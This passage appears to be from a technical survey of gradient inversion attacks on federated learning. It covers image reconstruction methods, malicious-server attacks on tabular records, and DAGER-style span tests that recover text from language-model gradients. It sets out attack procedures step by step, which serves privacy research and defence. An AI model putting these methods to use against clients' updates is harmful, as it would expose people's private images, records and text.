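The 2020 replay uses the same dummy images in every epoch and assumes the batches stay the same. Dimitrov and colleagues use a separate set of dummy images for each epoch, so ten epochs with 50 images require 500 dummy images. They randomly divide the labels into batches once and keep this division, because they found most divisions lead to similar weights at the end of an epoch.

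The dummy images from different epochs should show the same 50 pictures. The attacker does not know which dummy image in one epoch corresponds to which in another, but some quantities, such as the average of all 50 images, do not depend on the order. The attack adds a penalty whenever this average differs between two epochs. For colour photographs, it instead compares the maximum values of simple image features, which worked better. At the end, the attack pairs the most similar images across epochs and averages them, which removes much of the noise.

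Dimitrov and colleagues tried this on 100 clients with 50 images each, using FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters) and CIFAR-100. The networks were small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and had random weights. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR exceeded 20 decibels on FEMNIST or 19 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the share of images recovered when the attacker knows how many images of each class the client has.

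| Dataset and steps | Separate dummy images per epoch | Same dummy images in every epoch | Whole update treated as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, 10 | 42.3% | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| FEMNIST, 100 | 65.5% | 59.9% | 8.3% |
| FEMNIST, 500 | 49.5% | 14.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 58.8% | 15.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 12.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

At 100 steps, an attacker who ignores the local training recovers almost nothing, while the full attack recovers more than half of the images. The full attack does better at 100 steps than at 10. The 10-step clients went through their data once and the 100-step clients ten times, and Dimitrov and colleagues think repeated use makes an image easier to reconstruct. At 500 steps, with one image per batch, the attack does much worse on photographs.

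Shuffling the images between epochs does not protect the client. On FEMNIST, the attack recovered 60.7% of the images from clients that kept the same batches in every epoch, and slightly more from clients that shuffled. This may be because shuffling groups each image with different ones in each epoch, which helps the attacker tell them apart.

The attack also works, though less well, when the attacker guesses the number of epochs wrong. A server needs to know how many images and steps went into an update to weight it, but clients could keep the number of epochs and the batch size secret. For clients that had trained for five epochs, the recovery rate fell from 63.1% to 55.8% when the attacker assumed ten epochs and to 52.0% when the attacker assumed fifty, with the correct total number of steps in each case.

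The attack recovers fewer images when the labels are unknown, and this matters more. The rule that gives the label of a single image does not work over many steps, since the labels and weights both change from step to step. Dimitrov and colleagues instead estimate the class counts by feeding random data to the network at its initial and final weights and interpolating between the results. Using these estimates, the attack recovered 48.5% of the FEMNIST images and 46.0% of the CIFAR-100 images at 100 steps, and 21.4% and 6.7% at 500 steps.

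Most of these results come from the first round of federated training, when the network's weights are still random. On FEMNIST with known class counts, the recovery rate fell from 65.5% in the first round to 58.8% in the sixth and 38.4% in the eleventh. The eleventh round is still early in training, since Dimitrov and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 250 rounds in another experiment.

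### What the replay costs

To change the dummy input, the attacker needs to know how the final weights depend on its pixels. Differentiating one training step gives

dθₘ₊₁/dx = (I − τHₘ) dθₘ/dx − τJₘ,

where I is the identity matrix, Jₘ is the matrix J from the attack on a single gradient, and Hₘ contains the gradient's derivatives with respect to the weights, both at θₘ. The term with Jₘ is the direct effect of the image on this step, and it is the only one in an attack on a single gradient. The other term carries forward the effect that the image had on all earlier steps.

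The software runs the training forwards and then works backwards from the last step to the first. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does memory, because the software has to keep each step's weights and intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up roughly 45 megabytes, so storing them for a hundred steps takes 4.5 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results. A thousand-step fine-tuning run would need ten times as much. An attacker can save memory by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others, but this takes more time.

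The attacker also repeats the replay for every change to the dummy input. Dimitrov and colleagues made 200 such changes, so attacking a client that took 100 steps required 20,000 simulated training steps. On one GPU, their FEMNIST experiment took half an hour for 10 local steps, 4.25 hours for 100 and 7.5 hours for 500. The CIFAR-100 experiment with 100 steps took 36 hours, compared with three hours for an attack that treats the update as one gradient. They argue that the slowness of the attack gives clients little protection, since a server can store the updates and attack them later.

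High learning rates cause a different problem. The factors (I − τHₘ) multiply from step to step. In the one-weight example, the factor is 1 − τx², which is 0.6 for x = 2 and τ = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.6 it would be −1.4, and the product would grow in magnitude with every step. Small changes to the image would then cause huge changes in the final weights, making the search very difficult. This may be why the 2020 attack failed at its highest learning rate.

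### Longer training without a replay

Newer attacks avoid the replay by approximating the sum of gradients. In the one-weight example, the two gradients, −2 and −1.2, average −1.6, which is the gradient at w = 0.1. An attacker can double this one gradient and get the same update as from a full replay. SME, a method from 2023, searches for such a point on the straight line between the initial and final weights while it reconstructs the images.

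In a network with many weights, there may be no single point where the gradient matches the average gradient, because the average for one weight may match at one place and the average for another weight somewhere else. Ghosh and Bhattacharya measured the resulting error using the true images and the hidden weights. The gradient at the best single point on the client's actual path had a cosine distance from the average gradient of 0.024 after 100 steps and 0.045 after 250. Averaging the gradients at two points on a fitted curve reduced these distances to 0.008 and 0.014.

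Two recent attacks use this finding. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averages the gradients at two points around a centre that can lie off the straight line. Ghosh and Bhattacharya use seven points along a curve. Each iteration then takes the same amount of computation whether the client took 100 steps or 250. Xia and colleagues needed 25 seconds and about 340 megabytes of memory to attack a client that took 100 steps on 50 images.

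Ghosh and Bhattacharya compared several methods on CIFAR-100. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels.

| Method | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack without replay | 15.01 | 12.28 |
| SME | 21.88 | 18.26 |
| NL-SME, earlier version with one point | 25.77 | 20.29 |
| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.52 | 23.20 |

In their own tests, Xia and colleagues report 26.12 and 23.94 decibels for the current version of NL-SME with two points, so it is unclear which of the two newest attacks is better. Both attacks lose quality between 100 and 250 steps. Xia and colleagues tried updates of 5 to 250 steps and got their best reconstructions at 25. Quality then declines gradually, and at 250 steps the typical pixel is still off by only about 6% of the full range.

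The main comparisons leave out attacks that replay the training, but Xia and colleagues tested one, Dimitrov's method, in an additional experiment on a network at different stages of federated training. NL-SME was better on all four image measures at the start and after 5 and 10 rounds. After 20 rounds, Dimitrov's method had higher PSNR and SSIM, while NL-SME was better on the other two measures. The experiment covered only one client, but it suggests that NL-SME, an approximation that takes less computation, may lose its advantage as the network learns.

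Nearly all of these successes involve small networks with two convolutional layers. Guo and colleagues ran the 2020 attack on federated averaging with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 images, and got much worse results. The PSNR was only 11.5 to 15.2 decibels even when the attacker knew the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs and replayed the training exactly, and 10.9 to 13.7 decibels with wrong settings. Guo and colleagues conclude that training locally for several steps is itself a defence. However, going from one epoch to five hardly changed their scores, and they did not use Dimitrov's separate dummy images. The deeper network may have protected the images at least as much as the extra steps did.

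## Repeating the attack on modern image networks

Attacks on long updates have mostly succeeded against small networks, and the best reconstructed photographs in the 2020 paper came from single images and older ResNets. Researchers have since returned to single gradients, the easiest case for the attacker, to test whether the attack still works on current image networks. Some also gave the attacker a trained image generator to help with the search.

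### Labels and batch statistics

Huang and colleagues showed in 2021 that the strongest attacks of the time relied on the hidden assumption about batch normalisation and also assumed that the attacker knew the private images' labels.

An attacker can usually work out the labels of a small batch from its gradient if no two images share a class. Even an attacker who knows every label has trouble separating images of the same class. Guo and colleagues ran the 2020 attack on batches of four CIFAR-10 images. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 22.0 decibels when all four images came from different classes, 20.0 when two shared a class, 18.4 when three did and 14.0 when all four did. In the last case, the gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch, which left the attack little information for telling the images apart.

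The batch statistics can leak more than earlier attackers noticed. Batch-normalisation layers keep running averages for use after training, and some clients send these back with their update. With the usual setting, each training step computes

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean.

Earlier attacks used the new running average to approximate the batch mean. Valadi and colleagues point out that the server can solve for the batch mean exactly, because it also knows the old average it sent to the client. If the new batch has a weight of 0.1, the old average was 0.50 and the new one is 0.53, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The calculation is exact only for a single training step, and the attacker has to know the weight. If the client doesn't share its running averages, the attacker can feed public images through the network and use their statistics instead.

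### Image generators as the attacker's tool

Total variation captures only the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar, while a trained image generator captures much more about what pictures look like. In all the attacks described here, the attacked model is still an image classifier, and the generator is a tool that the attacker has trained or downloaded.

The earlier attacks of this kind use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a picture G(z). The attacker adjusts the code instead of the pixels to find a z whose picture produces a gradient close to the observed one. This makes the search space much smaller, but the generator may be unable to produce the private picture. The GIAS attack therefore alternates between adjusting the code and adjusting the generator's weights. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*,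 object that this requires training a new generator for every image, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation. GIFD, a later attack, searches over the features in the generator's intermediate layers.

A diffusion model can take the place of the GAN. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pre-trained diffusion model and a public reference picture. The attack adds noise to the picture, uses the model to remove it in at most six steps, and computes the gradient the result would produce in the victim's classifier. It then changes the diffusion model's weights to bring this gradient closer to the observed one. After up to 200 rounds, the model has overfitted to the private picture and outputs a close copy of it. Each private picture requires its own fine-tuning run, which took about 130 seconds for a 256 × 256 face.

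Meng and colleagues compared their attack with several others on ImageNet.

| Attack | Image size | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack | 64 × 64 | 17.1 |
| GIAS | 64 × 64 | 13.4 |
| GIFD | 64 × 64 | 20.1 |
| Diffusion model fine-tuned on the gradient | 512 × 512 | 25.3 |

A generator does not guarantee a better result, since GIAS did worse than the 2020 attack, which had no generator. The diffusion model's score is impressive for such large pictures, but the victim was the small network from the 2019 DLG experiments, which suits gradient matching unusually well. Meng and colleagues followed the GIFD paper's settings for the other attacks, so the attacks may not have been compared under the same conditions. The result shows that a diffusion model can recover a large picture when the gradient is easy to invert, but it is not evidence that a deep modern classifier leaks such pictures.

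Generators also make success harder to judge. Guo and colleagues tested GGL, an attack that searches for the latent code of a GAN, by replacing the client's gradient with random noise. The attack still returned convincing pictures of the right kind of object, because it had the label and the generator could produce a realistic image of that class. A realistic picture from such an attack may therefore reveal nothing about the private image except its class. When Guo and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 images with a generator trained on ImageNet, the results did not even show the right kind of object. Du and colleagues similarly report that their attacks could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

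*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) leaves the search unchanged and uses a diffusion model to clean up its output. The attacker first collects public pictures similar to the client's, computes updates from them, and runs an existing attack on those updates. This gives pairs of damaged and original pictures, more than 100,000 in each experiment. The attacker trains a diffusion model on these pairs to turn the damaged picture into the original, then applies it to the reconstructions of the client's images.

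They tried this with two existing attacks. One targeted the gradient that VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, computed from 256 ImageNet photographs. The other targeted a ResNet-18 for face recognition after five epochs of local training on 16 faces. Besides the usual measures, they used DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned to human judgements, for which lower scores are better.

| Victim | PSNR | LPIPS | DreamSim |
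|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 12.4 → 14.8 | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| ResNet-18, faces | 17.8 → 19.5 | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 |

The faces improve on every measure. They also improve when the private faces come from a different collection than the ones used to train the diffusion model, though DreamSim then falls only from 0.54 to 0.37. LPIPS gets worse for the photographs, but Carletti and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to privacy, and Sun and colleagues' comparison with human judges supports them. But even the cleaned photographs are off by 18% of the full range at a typical pixel, and the procedure doesn't check cleaned pictures against the gradient again, so some of the new detail may be invented.

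Cleaning also depends on the attack recovering some of the image first. When Carletti and colleagues added enough noise to the VGG-16 gradients to make the attack fail, the diffusion model barely changed DreamSim, from 0.87 to 0.84, and slightly lowered the PSNR.

### Testing whether the gradient points to the picture

An attack may fail because the gradient doesn't contain enough information about the picture or because the search went wrong. Valadi and colleagues designed a probe to help tell these cases apart. It requires the true image, so it is a tool for researchers and defenders rather than an attack.

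The probe follows a straight path from a noise image x₀ to the true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x*.

The picture goes from pure noise at α = 0 to the private image at α = 1. At regular points along this path, the probe does the following.

1. Compute the cosine distance between the gradient of the current mixture and the client's gradient.
2. Take a small step along the path towards the true image and record how far the distance falls.
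3. Go back, take ten random steps of the same length, and record the largest fall among them.
4. Mark the point if the best random step lowered the distance more than the step towards the true image.

Valadi and colleagues repeat this for ten noise images and call the share of marked points between α = 0 and α = 0.9 the non-specificity rate, ν. When ν is near 0, the direction of the true image stands out from the random ones, but when ν is near 1, a search that starts from noise has nothing to guide it toward the true image.

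The random steps are necessary because every step along the path also removes noise, which alone might reduce the distance, whatever the private picture shows. For the same reason, the probe leaves out total variation, which rewards any smoother picture. The random steps are smooth patterns because ordinary pixel noise would almost never point in a useful direction in a space with so many dimensions and would be too easy to beat.

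The probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes through the network. A single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each needing more compute than one of those passes, and a proper search for good settings takes ten times as many. In these experiments, the attack never succeeded where ν was high, but it sometimes failed where ν was low.

### The order of layers in a ResNet-18

The clearest contrast in Valadi and colleagues' study is between two versions of ResNet. In the original, each convolution comes before its batch normalisation and ReLU, and another ReLU follows the point where the shortcut rejoins the main path. The later pre-activation version puts batch normalisation and ReLU before the convolution and leaves the shortcut untouched. The two versions have the same depth, width and capacity.

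Valadi and colleagues attacked both networks with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, using the exact batch statistics. Reconstructions from the pre-activation network still had recognizable content, while those from the original, post-activation network showed nothing meaningful. The SSIM scores were close, at 0.054 and 0.041, so they relied on visual inspection, which is more open to dispute.

The post-activation network did leak the client's images when the client computed the gradient in inference mode. In this mode, batch normalisation uses fixed averages, so each normalisation layer only multiplies its input by one constant and adds another. In training mode, which clients normally use, the averages come from the private images, so the gradient depends on those images in a more complex way. Valadi and colleagues think this makes the gradient harder to invert.

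### Object detectors

Earlier work had concentrated on classifiers. Valadi and colleagues also attacked three object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. Two of them, YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet, are convolutional, and the third, DETR, is based on a transformer. The attacker had the gradient computed from one picture and knew all the picture's labels.

| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode | Result in inference mode |
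|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Noise |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Noise |

In training mode, the attack failed on all three, and the probe gives a plausible reason. For YOLOv8-nano, the step towards the true image increased the distance at 52% of the points.

The one success matters little in practice, because people don't train YOLOv8 in inference mode and this copy still had random weights. For RetinaNet, the inference-mode result is the realistic one, since people usually fine-tune it with fixed batch normalisation. The attack failed in that mode too, although in the probe the direction of the true image stood out over the last third of the path.

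The YOLOv8-nano experiment also shows that a gradient can wrongly appear safe when the attack is run in single precision, which most software uses. The cosine distance changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the entire path, too little for single precision to resolve. The attack returned a uniform image in single precision and recovered the faint structure only in double precision.

### Full-size ImageNet networks

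Valadi and colleagues then attacked five trained classifiers in their standard ImageNet form, using pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. ViT-B/16, Swin-T and SwinV2-T are vision transformers, ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines both approaches. The conditions favoured the attacker, with one picture per gradient, known labels and no dropout. The researchers chose the picture that leaked most from Swin-T out of five candidates, then ran the attack 30 times on each network.

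| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

Even Swin-T stopped leaking when the batch contained a second picture. Its SSIM fell to 0.108 and the reconstruction was little more than noise.

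These results are far worse for the attacker than the clear photographs of fish that Geiping and colleagues recovered from a ResNet-152. They also differ greatly from the SSIM of 0.87 that Scheliga and colleagues reported for a vision transformer without dropout. Scheliga and colleagues used small CIFAR-10 images and a different configuration of ViT-B/16, and such details can determine whether an attack succeeds. Almost nothing could be recovered from SwinV2-T here, but it leaked its images fully after Valadi and colleagues adapted its first layers to 32 × 32 pictures. The adapted layers keep more spatial detail than the standard ones, which shrink the picture early. A successful attack on a network adapted in this way is therefore weak evidence about the standard network on full-size images.

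Swin-T normalises before each block and SwinV2-T normalises after it, which resembles the contrast between the two ResNets. But SwinV2-T also changes how attention works, so the order of the layers may not be the reason their results differ.

### Starting from a damaged copy of the picture

To separate what the attacker already knows from what the gradient adds, Valadi and colleagues mixed the true picture with a chosen amount of noise and ran the full attack with the mixture as the dummy input. Knowing some of the actual pixels is better than any prior knowledge a real attacker could have. The starting point should hardly matter if the gradient determines the picture, but otherwise a better start should give a better result.

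They ran this test on the five networks adapted to CIFAR-10. For Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack recovered the picture accurately from every starting picture, including pure noise. For the other three, the quality of the result depended on the starting picture. With MaxViT-T, the LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting picture got noisier. The attack still improved on its starting pictures, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to total variation, which removes noise from any picture.

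The probe suggests that these three networks do not all fail for the same reason. For MaxViT-T, ν was 0.76, so the search had little to guide it. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, ν was 0.09 and 0.01. In both, the true image stood out along the path, but an attack that was free to leave the path ended at a different image. Valadi and colleagues think many different images match these gradients about equally well. They conclude that the gradients lack the necessary information, though they have not yet tested for such false matches directly.

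An experiment by Du and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. They attacked GoogleNet, an older classifier, once using the full gradient and once using only the part from a single early block, which holds 2.27% of the weights. The smaller part gave a much better reconstruction, with an LPIPS of 0.088 against 0.205. The full gradient includes that part, so it must have contained enough information for the better reconstruction, but the search failed to find it. Valadi and colleagues let their attack weight layers differently, which partly addresses this problem, but a better search might still succeed where theirs failed.

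### How far the negative results reach

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-optimised image networks. They limit this conclusion to an honest-but-curious server, to image classification and detection, and to attacks without a trained generator or similar prior knowledge. They tested only one picture per setting. At 224 × 224 pixels, the probe gave ν = 0 for every network, including those where the attack produced noise, because its random steps were too weak to compete, so the ImageNet results rest only on failed attacks. Valadi and colleagues also warn that medical imaging often uses small, low-resolution and pre-activation networks, which resemble the ones that leaked.

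Experiments in two surveys fit the general picture. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the 2020 attack did worse on a single image with a ResNet-50 than on 64 images with a ResNet-18. Du and colleagues got good results only for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. They also attacked nine classifiers throughout 100 rounds of federated training and found that the risk was mostly in the early rounds. With VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds.

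The shortcuts that nearly all deep networks now have help the attacker, though. When Du and colleagues cut any one of them in a ResNet, the attack worked less well. Du and colleagues also prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the gradient, some other batch must produce the same gradient. This theorem sets only a weak limit in practice. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so for a ResNet-18 the theorem applies only to batches of more than about 70 photographs.

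The most direct counterexample is GradViT, a 2022 attack. According to Valadi and colleagues, it reconstructs 224 × 224 pictures from the gradients of vision transformers, and its developers found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, whereas Valadi and colleagues found ViT-B/16 the hardest network to attack. The results probably differ because GradViT guides its search with batch-normalisation statistics from a separate, pre-trained convolutional network. Valadi and colleagues exclude such attacks because a server may not have comparable knowledge of its clients' private data. That assumption is reasonable for unusual hospital scans but much less so for everyday photographs, since anyone can download a network trained on those. After Guo and colleagues' test with random noise, it is also fair to ask how much of the detail in GradViT's reconstructions comes from the gradient.

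### A malicious server and a certificate of success

A server that tampers with training can do much better. Guo and colleagues tested an attack called Robbing the Fed, in which the server adds a specially designed but easily noticed layer to the front of a ResNet-18. The attack recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in a single batch and at full ImageNet size.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that changes only the network's weights, not its architecture. It requires a fully connected network and clients who do not check the weights they receive. The paper's main results are for tables of numbers, such as census records. An attacker can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a wrong income or age looks as plausible as a right one, so the attack also checks its own results.

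The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights w but a different bias b. A neuron responds to a record x only if w · x + b is positive, so each neuron responds to a slightly larger group of records than the one before. The server chooses the later layers so that it can put the gradients of neighbouring neurons on the same scale and subtract them, which leaves only the contributions of records that activate one neuron but not the other. If there is just one such record, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers it exactly, as in the fully connected layer discussed earlier.

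To check that a group contains only one record, the server divides it further in the next round and changes the weights of the last layer. If each new group contains at most one record, the old difference is a weighted sum of the new ones. If two records still share a group, the new weights will almost certainly have changed the two records' contributions by different factors, so no such sum exists and the server keeps dividing.

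Diana and colleagues tried this on a client that used all 2,048 of its income records in every update. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and had verified them all by round 12. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, and after four it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker could not tell apart. These results are consistent with those of Valadi and colleagues, who studied honest servers and image networks, but they show how much that paper's conclusion depends on those two conditions.

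### The Swedish hospital pilot

Valadi and colleagues open their paper with a real project that this risk affected. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which patients would return to hospital after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the pilot and concluded in a 2023 report that the local model weights might contain sensitive information and that gradient inversion, though not trivial, could let someone reconstruct private data from another participant. According to Valadi and colleagues, the providers did not extend the project as a result, despite its clear potential to improve care.

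They present the case as a warning against overestimating the threat. Their experiments cannot show that the regulator was wrong, because the pilot used tables of patient data and they tested only image networks. Diana and colleagues' attack works on tables, but only with a malicious server and a fully connected network. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, citing a 2026 government inquiry. Officials increasingly regard it as a way to share data responsibly, provided that someone assesses each project's risks.

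## Recovering text from the gradients of language models

An honest-but-curious server can recover more than a hundred sentences almost word for word from a single gradient of a language model. It learns little from the gradient that a modern image classifier computes on a full-size photograph, even though language models are far larger. Because text consists of words from a known list, the most exact attack on language models can check which words fit the gradient instead of adjusting a dummy input.

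### Gradient matching on text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the base version of GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers. These numbers can take any value, so an attacker can start from random embeddings, adjust them as Geiping and colleagues adjust pixels, and then replace each one with the closest embedding in the table.

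In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to recover text from the gradients of BERT, a language model used mostly for classifying text, and of several related models. They noticed that most entries of these gradients are close to zero, so the few large ones dominate the Euclidean distance. They therefore added the sum of absolute differences to the distance and gave more weight to the layers nearest the input. On CoLA, a collection of short example sentences from linguistics books, TAG recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens.

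Deng and colleagues also explain why text is harder to recover than images. A small error in an embedding can turn it into an unrelated word, while small errors in pixel values still leave the right picture. There are far more possible tokens at each position than possible values for a pixel. The private part of a text is often a name or a date, which a reconstruction can miss even if it gets most of the other words right.

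Word order is also hard to recover, because different orders of the same words may match the observed gradient about equally well. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "weather is nice" and "nice weather is". An optimiser that changes the embeddings gradually can hardly swap two words, because it would have to pass through meaningless blends of them. LAMP therefore alternates between 75 steps of ordinary gradient matching and 200 random rearrangements, each of which swaps two tokens or moves a token or a phrase. It keeps a rearrangement if this lowers the sum of the gradient distance and a penalty for text that GPT-2 considers unlikely. This penalty serves the same purpose as the total variation penalty in attacks on images.

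Researchers score reconstructed text with ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many single tokens or words the reconstruction shares with the original. ROUGE-2 measures how many adjacent pairs they share, which makes it sensitive to word order. On single CoLA sentences with BERT, TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1 but only 10.2 on ROUGE-2, while LAMP scored 89.6 and 51.9. When Balunović and colleagues removed LAMP's GPT-2 penalty but kept its rearrangements, ROUGE-2 fell to 26.6, slightly worse than with no rearrangements.

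Balunović and colleagues also ran LAMP with both the cosine distance, which compares only the gradients' direction, and TAG's distance. The two did about equally well on the original BERT. After two epochs of fine-tuning, ROUGE-1 on CoLA was still 85.8 with the cosine distance but had dropped from 87.5 to 40.3 with TAG's. The researchers think the cosine distance works better with small gradients because it ignores their length. With several sentences in a batch, though, TAG's distance usually did better.

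Both attacks work poorly on longer texts and larger batches. On batches of four film-review sentences, typically 14 to 27 words long, LAMP's ROUGE-2 score was at most 4.2.

### The span test

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, gave up the search for embeddings and tested the tokens of the vocabulary one at a time. Their test starts from the gradient of a linear layer. Simple division recovers the layer's input if there is only one, but a language model sends many tokens through the same layer, and their contributions add up. If the token embeddings are x₁ to x_b, and δ₁ to δ_b are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs for each token, then the gradient of the weight matrix W is

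∂L/∂W = x₁δ₁ᵀ + x₂δ₂ᵀ + … + x_bδ_bᵀ.

Every column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the token embeddings. The weights come from the δ vectors, which the attacker does not know. The set of all weighted sums that one can form from the columns is their span. Petrov and colleagues prove that the span of the columns equals the span of the token embeddings under two conditions:

- the text has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers (b < d), and
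- the vectors δ₁ to δ_b are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

All the client's tokens then lie in the span, but a random vector almost certainly does not, because the span has fewer dimensions than the whole space.

Suppose that embeddings have three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, "rain" with the embedding (1, 0, 2) and "stops" with (0, 1, 1). Let δ be (1, 2, −1) for "rain" and (3, −1, 1) for "stops". The first column of the gradient is

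1 · (1, 0, 2) + 3 · (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 5),

and the other two are (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 1, −1). The attacker sees only these three columns. All of them lie in one plane, in which the third number is always twice the first plus the second. The attacker can now go through the vocabulary.

| Token | Embedding | Twice the first plus the second | Third number | In the plane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
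| snow | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | No |
| stops | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| soon | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0 | No |

The test finds both words without guessing what the text says. If the client adds "snow" to the text, the three embeddings span the entire three-dimensional space instead of a plane, so every token in the vocabulary passes and the test is useless. The number of tokens therefore has to stay below the dimension.

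The condition on the δ vectors matters too. If δ for "stops" were twice δ for "rain", every column would be a multiple of (1, 2, 4), and neither word's vector would lie on that line. Petrov and colleagues report that the condition holds in practice.

Because of rounding error, even a correct embedding never lies exactly in the span. The attack therefore accepts a token if its embedding's distance from the span is below a small threshold, 10⁻⁵ in the experiments.

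### From tokens to sentences

The span test on the first layer shows which tokens occur in the batch, but not which belong to the same sentence. DAGER uses the second layer to work out which tokens belong together. GPT-2 and most newer chat models are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The second layer's input at the fifth token therefore depends only on the first five tokens.

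1. Compute the span of the gradient for the query matrix in the first attention layer. Attention layers are where a model combines information from different tokens, and the query matrix is one of the linear maps at their entrance.
2. Compute the embedding of every vocabulary token at every possible position, and keep those that lie in the span.
3. Treat each remaining token for the first position as the beginning of a sentence. Run it through the first block of the model, and check whether the result lies in the span of the second attention layer's gradient.
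4. Extend each beginning that passes by every remaining token for the next position, and repeat the check.
5. Stop when no extension passes.

Step 4 rejects correct words in a wrong combination because they produce a vector that never reached the second layer during training. In one test with 32 sentences and 391 tokens, step 2 reduced about 50,000 candidates for the first position to fewer than 300, and step 3 left exactly the 32 correct ones.

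The attacker needs the model's weights, its vocabulary, and the gradients of the two query matrices. Unlike LAMP, the attack does not need the labels, the sentence lengths, or a second language model to judge how natural the text sounds.

Petrov and colleagues tested it on film-review sentences with GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, and LLaMA-2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

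| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The attack on GPT-2 collapses where the theory predicts, since 64 such sentences usually have more than 768 tokens. With the shorter CoLA sentences, it still recovered all 64 perfectly. The larger model leaks more text because its embeddings are longer. A batch of 128 film-review sentences took about five hours on LLaMA-2, while a batch of eight took about two minutes on GPT-2. The attack also works on long texts if the total number of tokens stays below the embedding dimension. In one experiment, it recovered 512-token passages from court documents perfectly from GPT-2, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1.

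BERT is harder to attack because it is an encoder. Every position uses information from the whole sentence, so the attacker cannot build a sentence token by token and has to test complete sentences. The number of combinations grows exponentially with length, and the attack stops after ten million. It still recovered single sentences perfectly, but ROUGE-1 fell to 37.1 with eight film-review sentences.

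The span test also works well under federated averaging. If training does not change the embedding table, the first layer receives the same embeddings at every local step, so each gradient is a mixture of the same vectors, and so is their sum. The attacker does not need to replay the local training or, for the first layer, know the learning rate. The second layer's inputs change during training, but only slightly at low learning rates. After ten epochs on 16 sentences in batches of four, ROUGE-1 was 95.4, and it was 84.2 at five times the learning rate. This argument requires plain gradient descent, since Adam's rescaling would generally move the update out of the span.

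### Larger batches and inexact gradients

Two attacks from 2026 try to extend the span test to cases where it fails. *SOMP* (Li and Li, March 2026) is meant for large batches of long texts and treats closeness to the span as one clue among several. The attack first ranks the vocabulary and keeps between about 1,000 and 3,200 tokens. It then composes many candidate texts from these tokens, preferring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and picks the small set of candidates whose gradients have a weighted sum closest to the observed gradient. This last stage is gradient matching, except that the attacker chooses from a finite list instead of adjusting a dummy input. Removing this stage hurt the results more than any other change.

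Li and Li compared SOMP with their own implementation of DAGER on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. With one review in the batch, both attacks had a ROUGE-1 above 99. With eight, SOMP scored 88.4 and DAGER 69.3. With 16, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on a stricter measure, though Li and Li call this measure ROUGE-L in one table and list some of the same numbers as ROUGE-2 in another. They report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128, but show this only as a curve.

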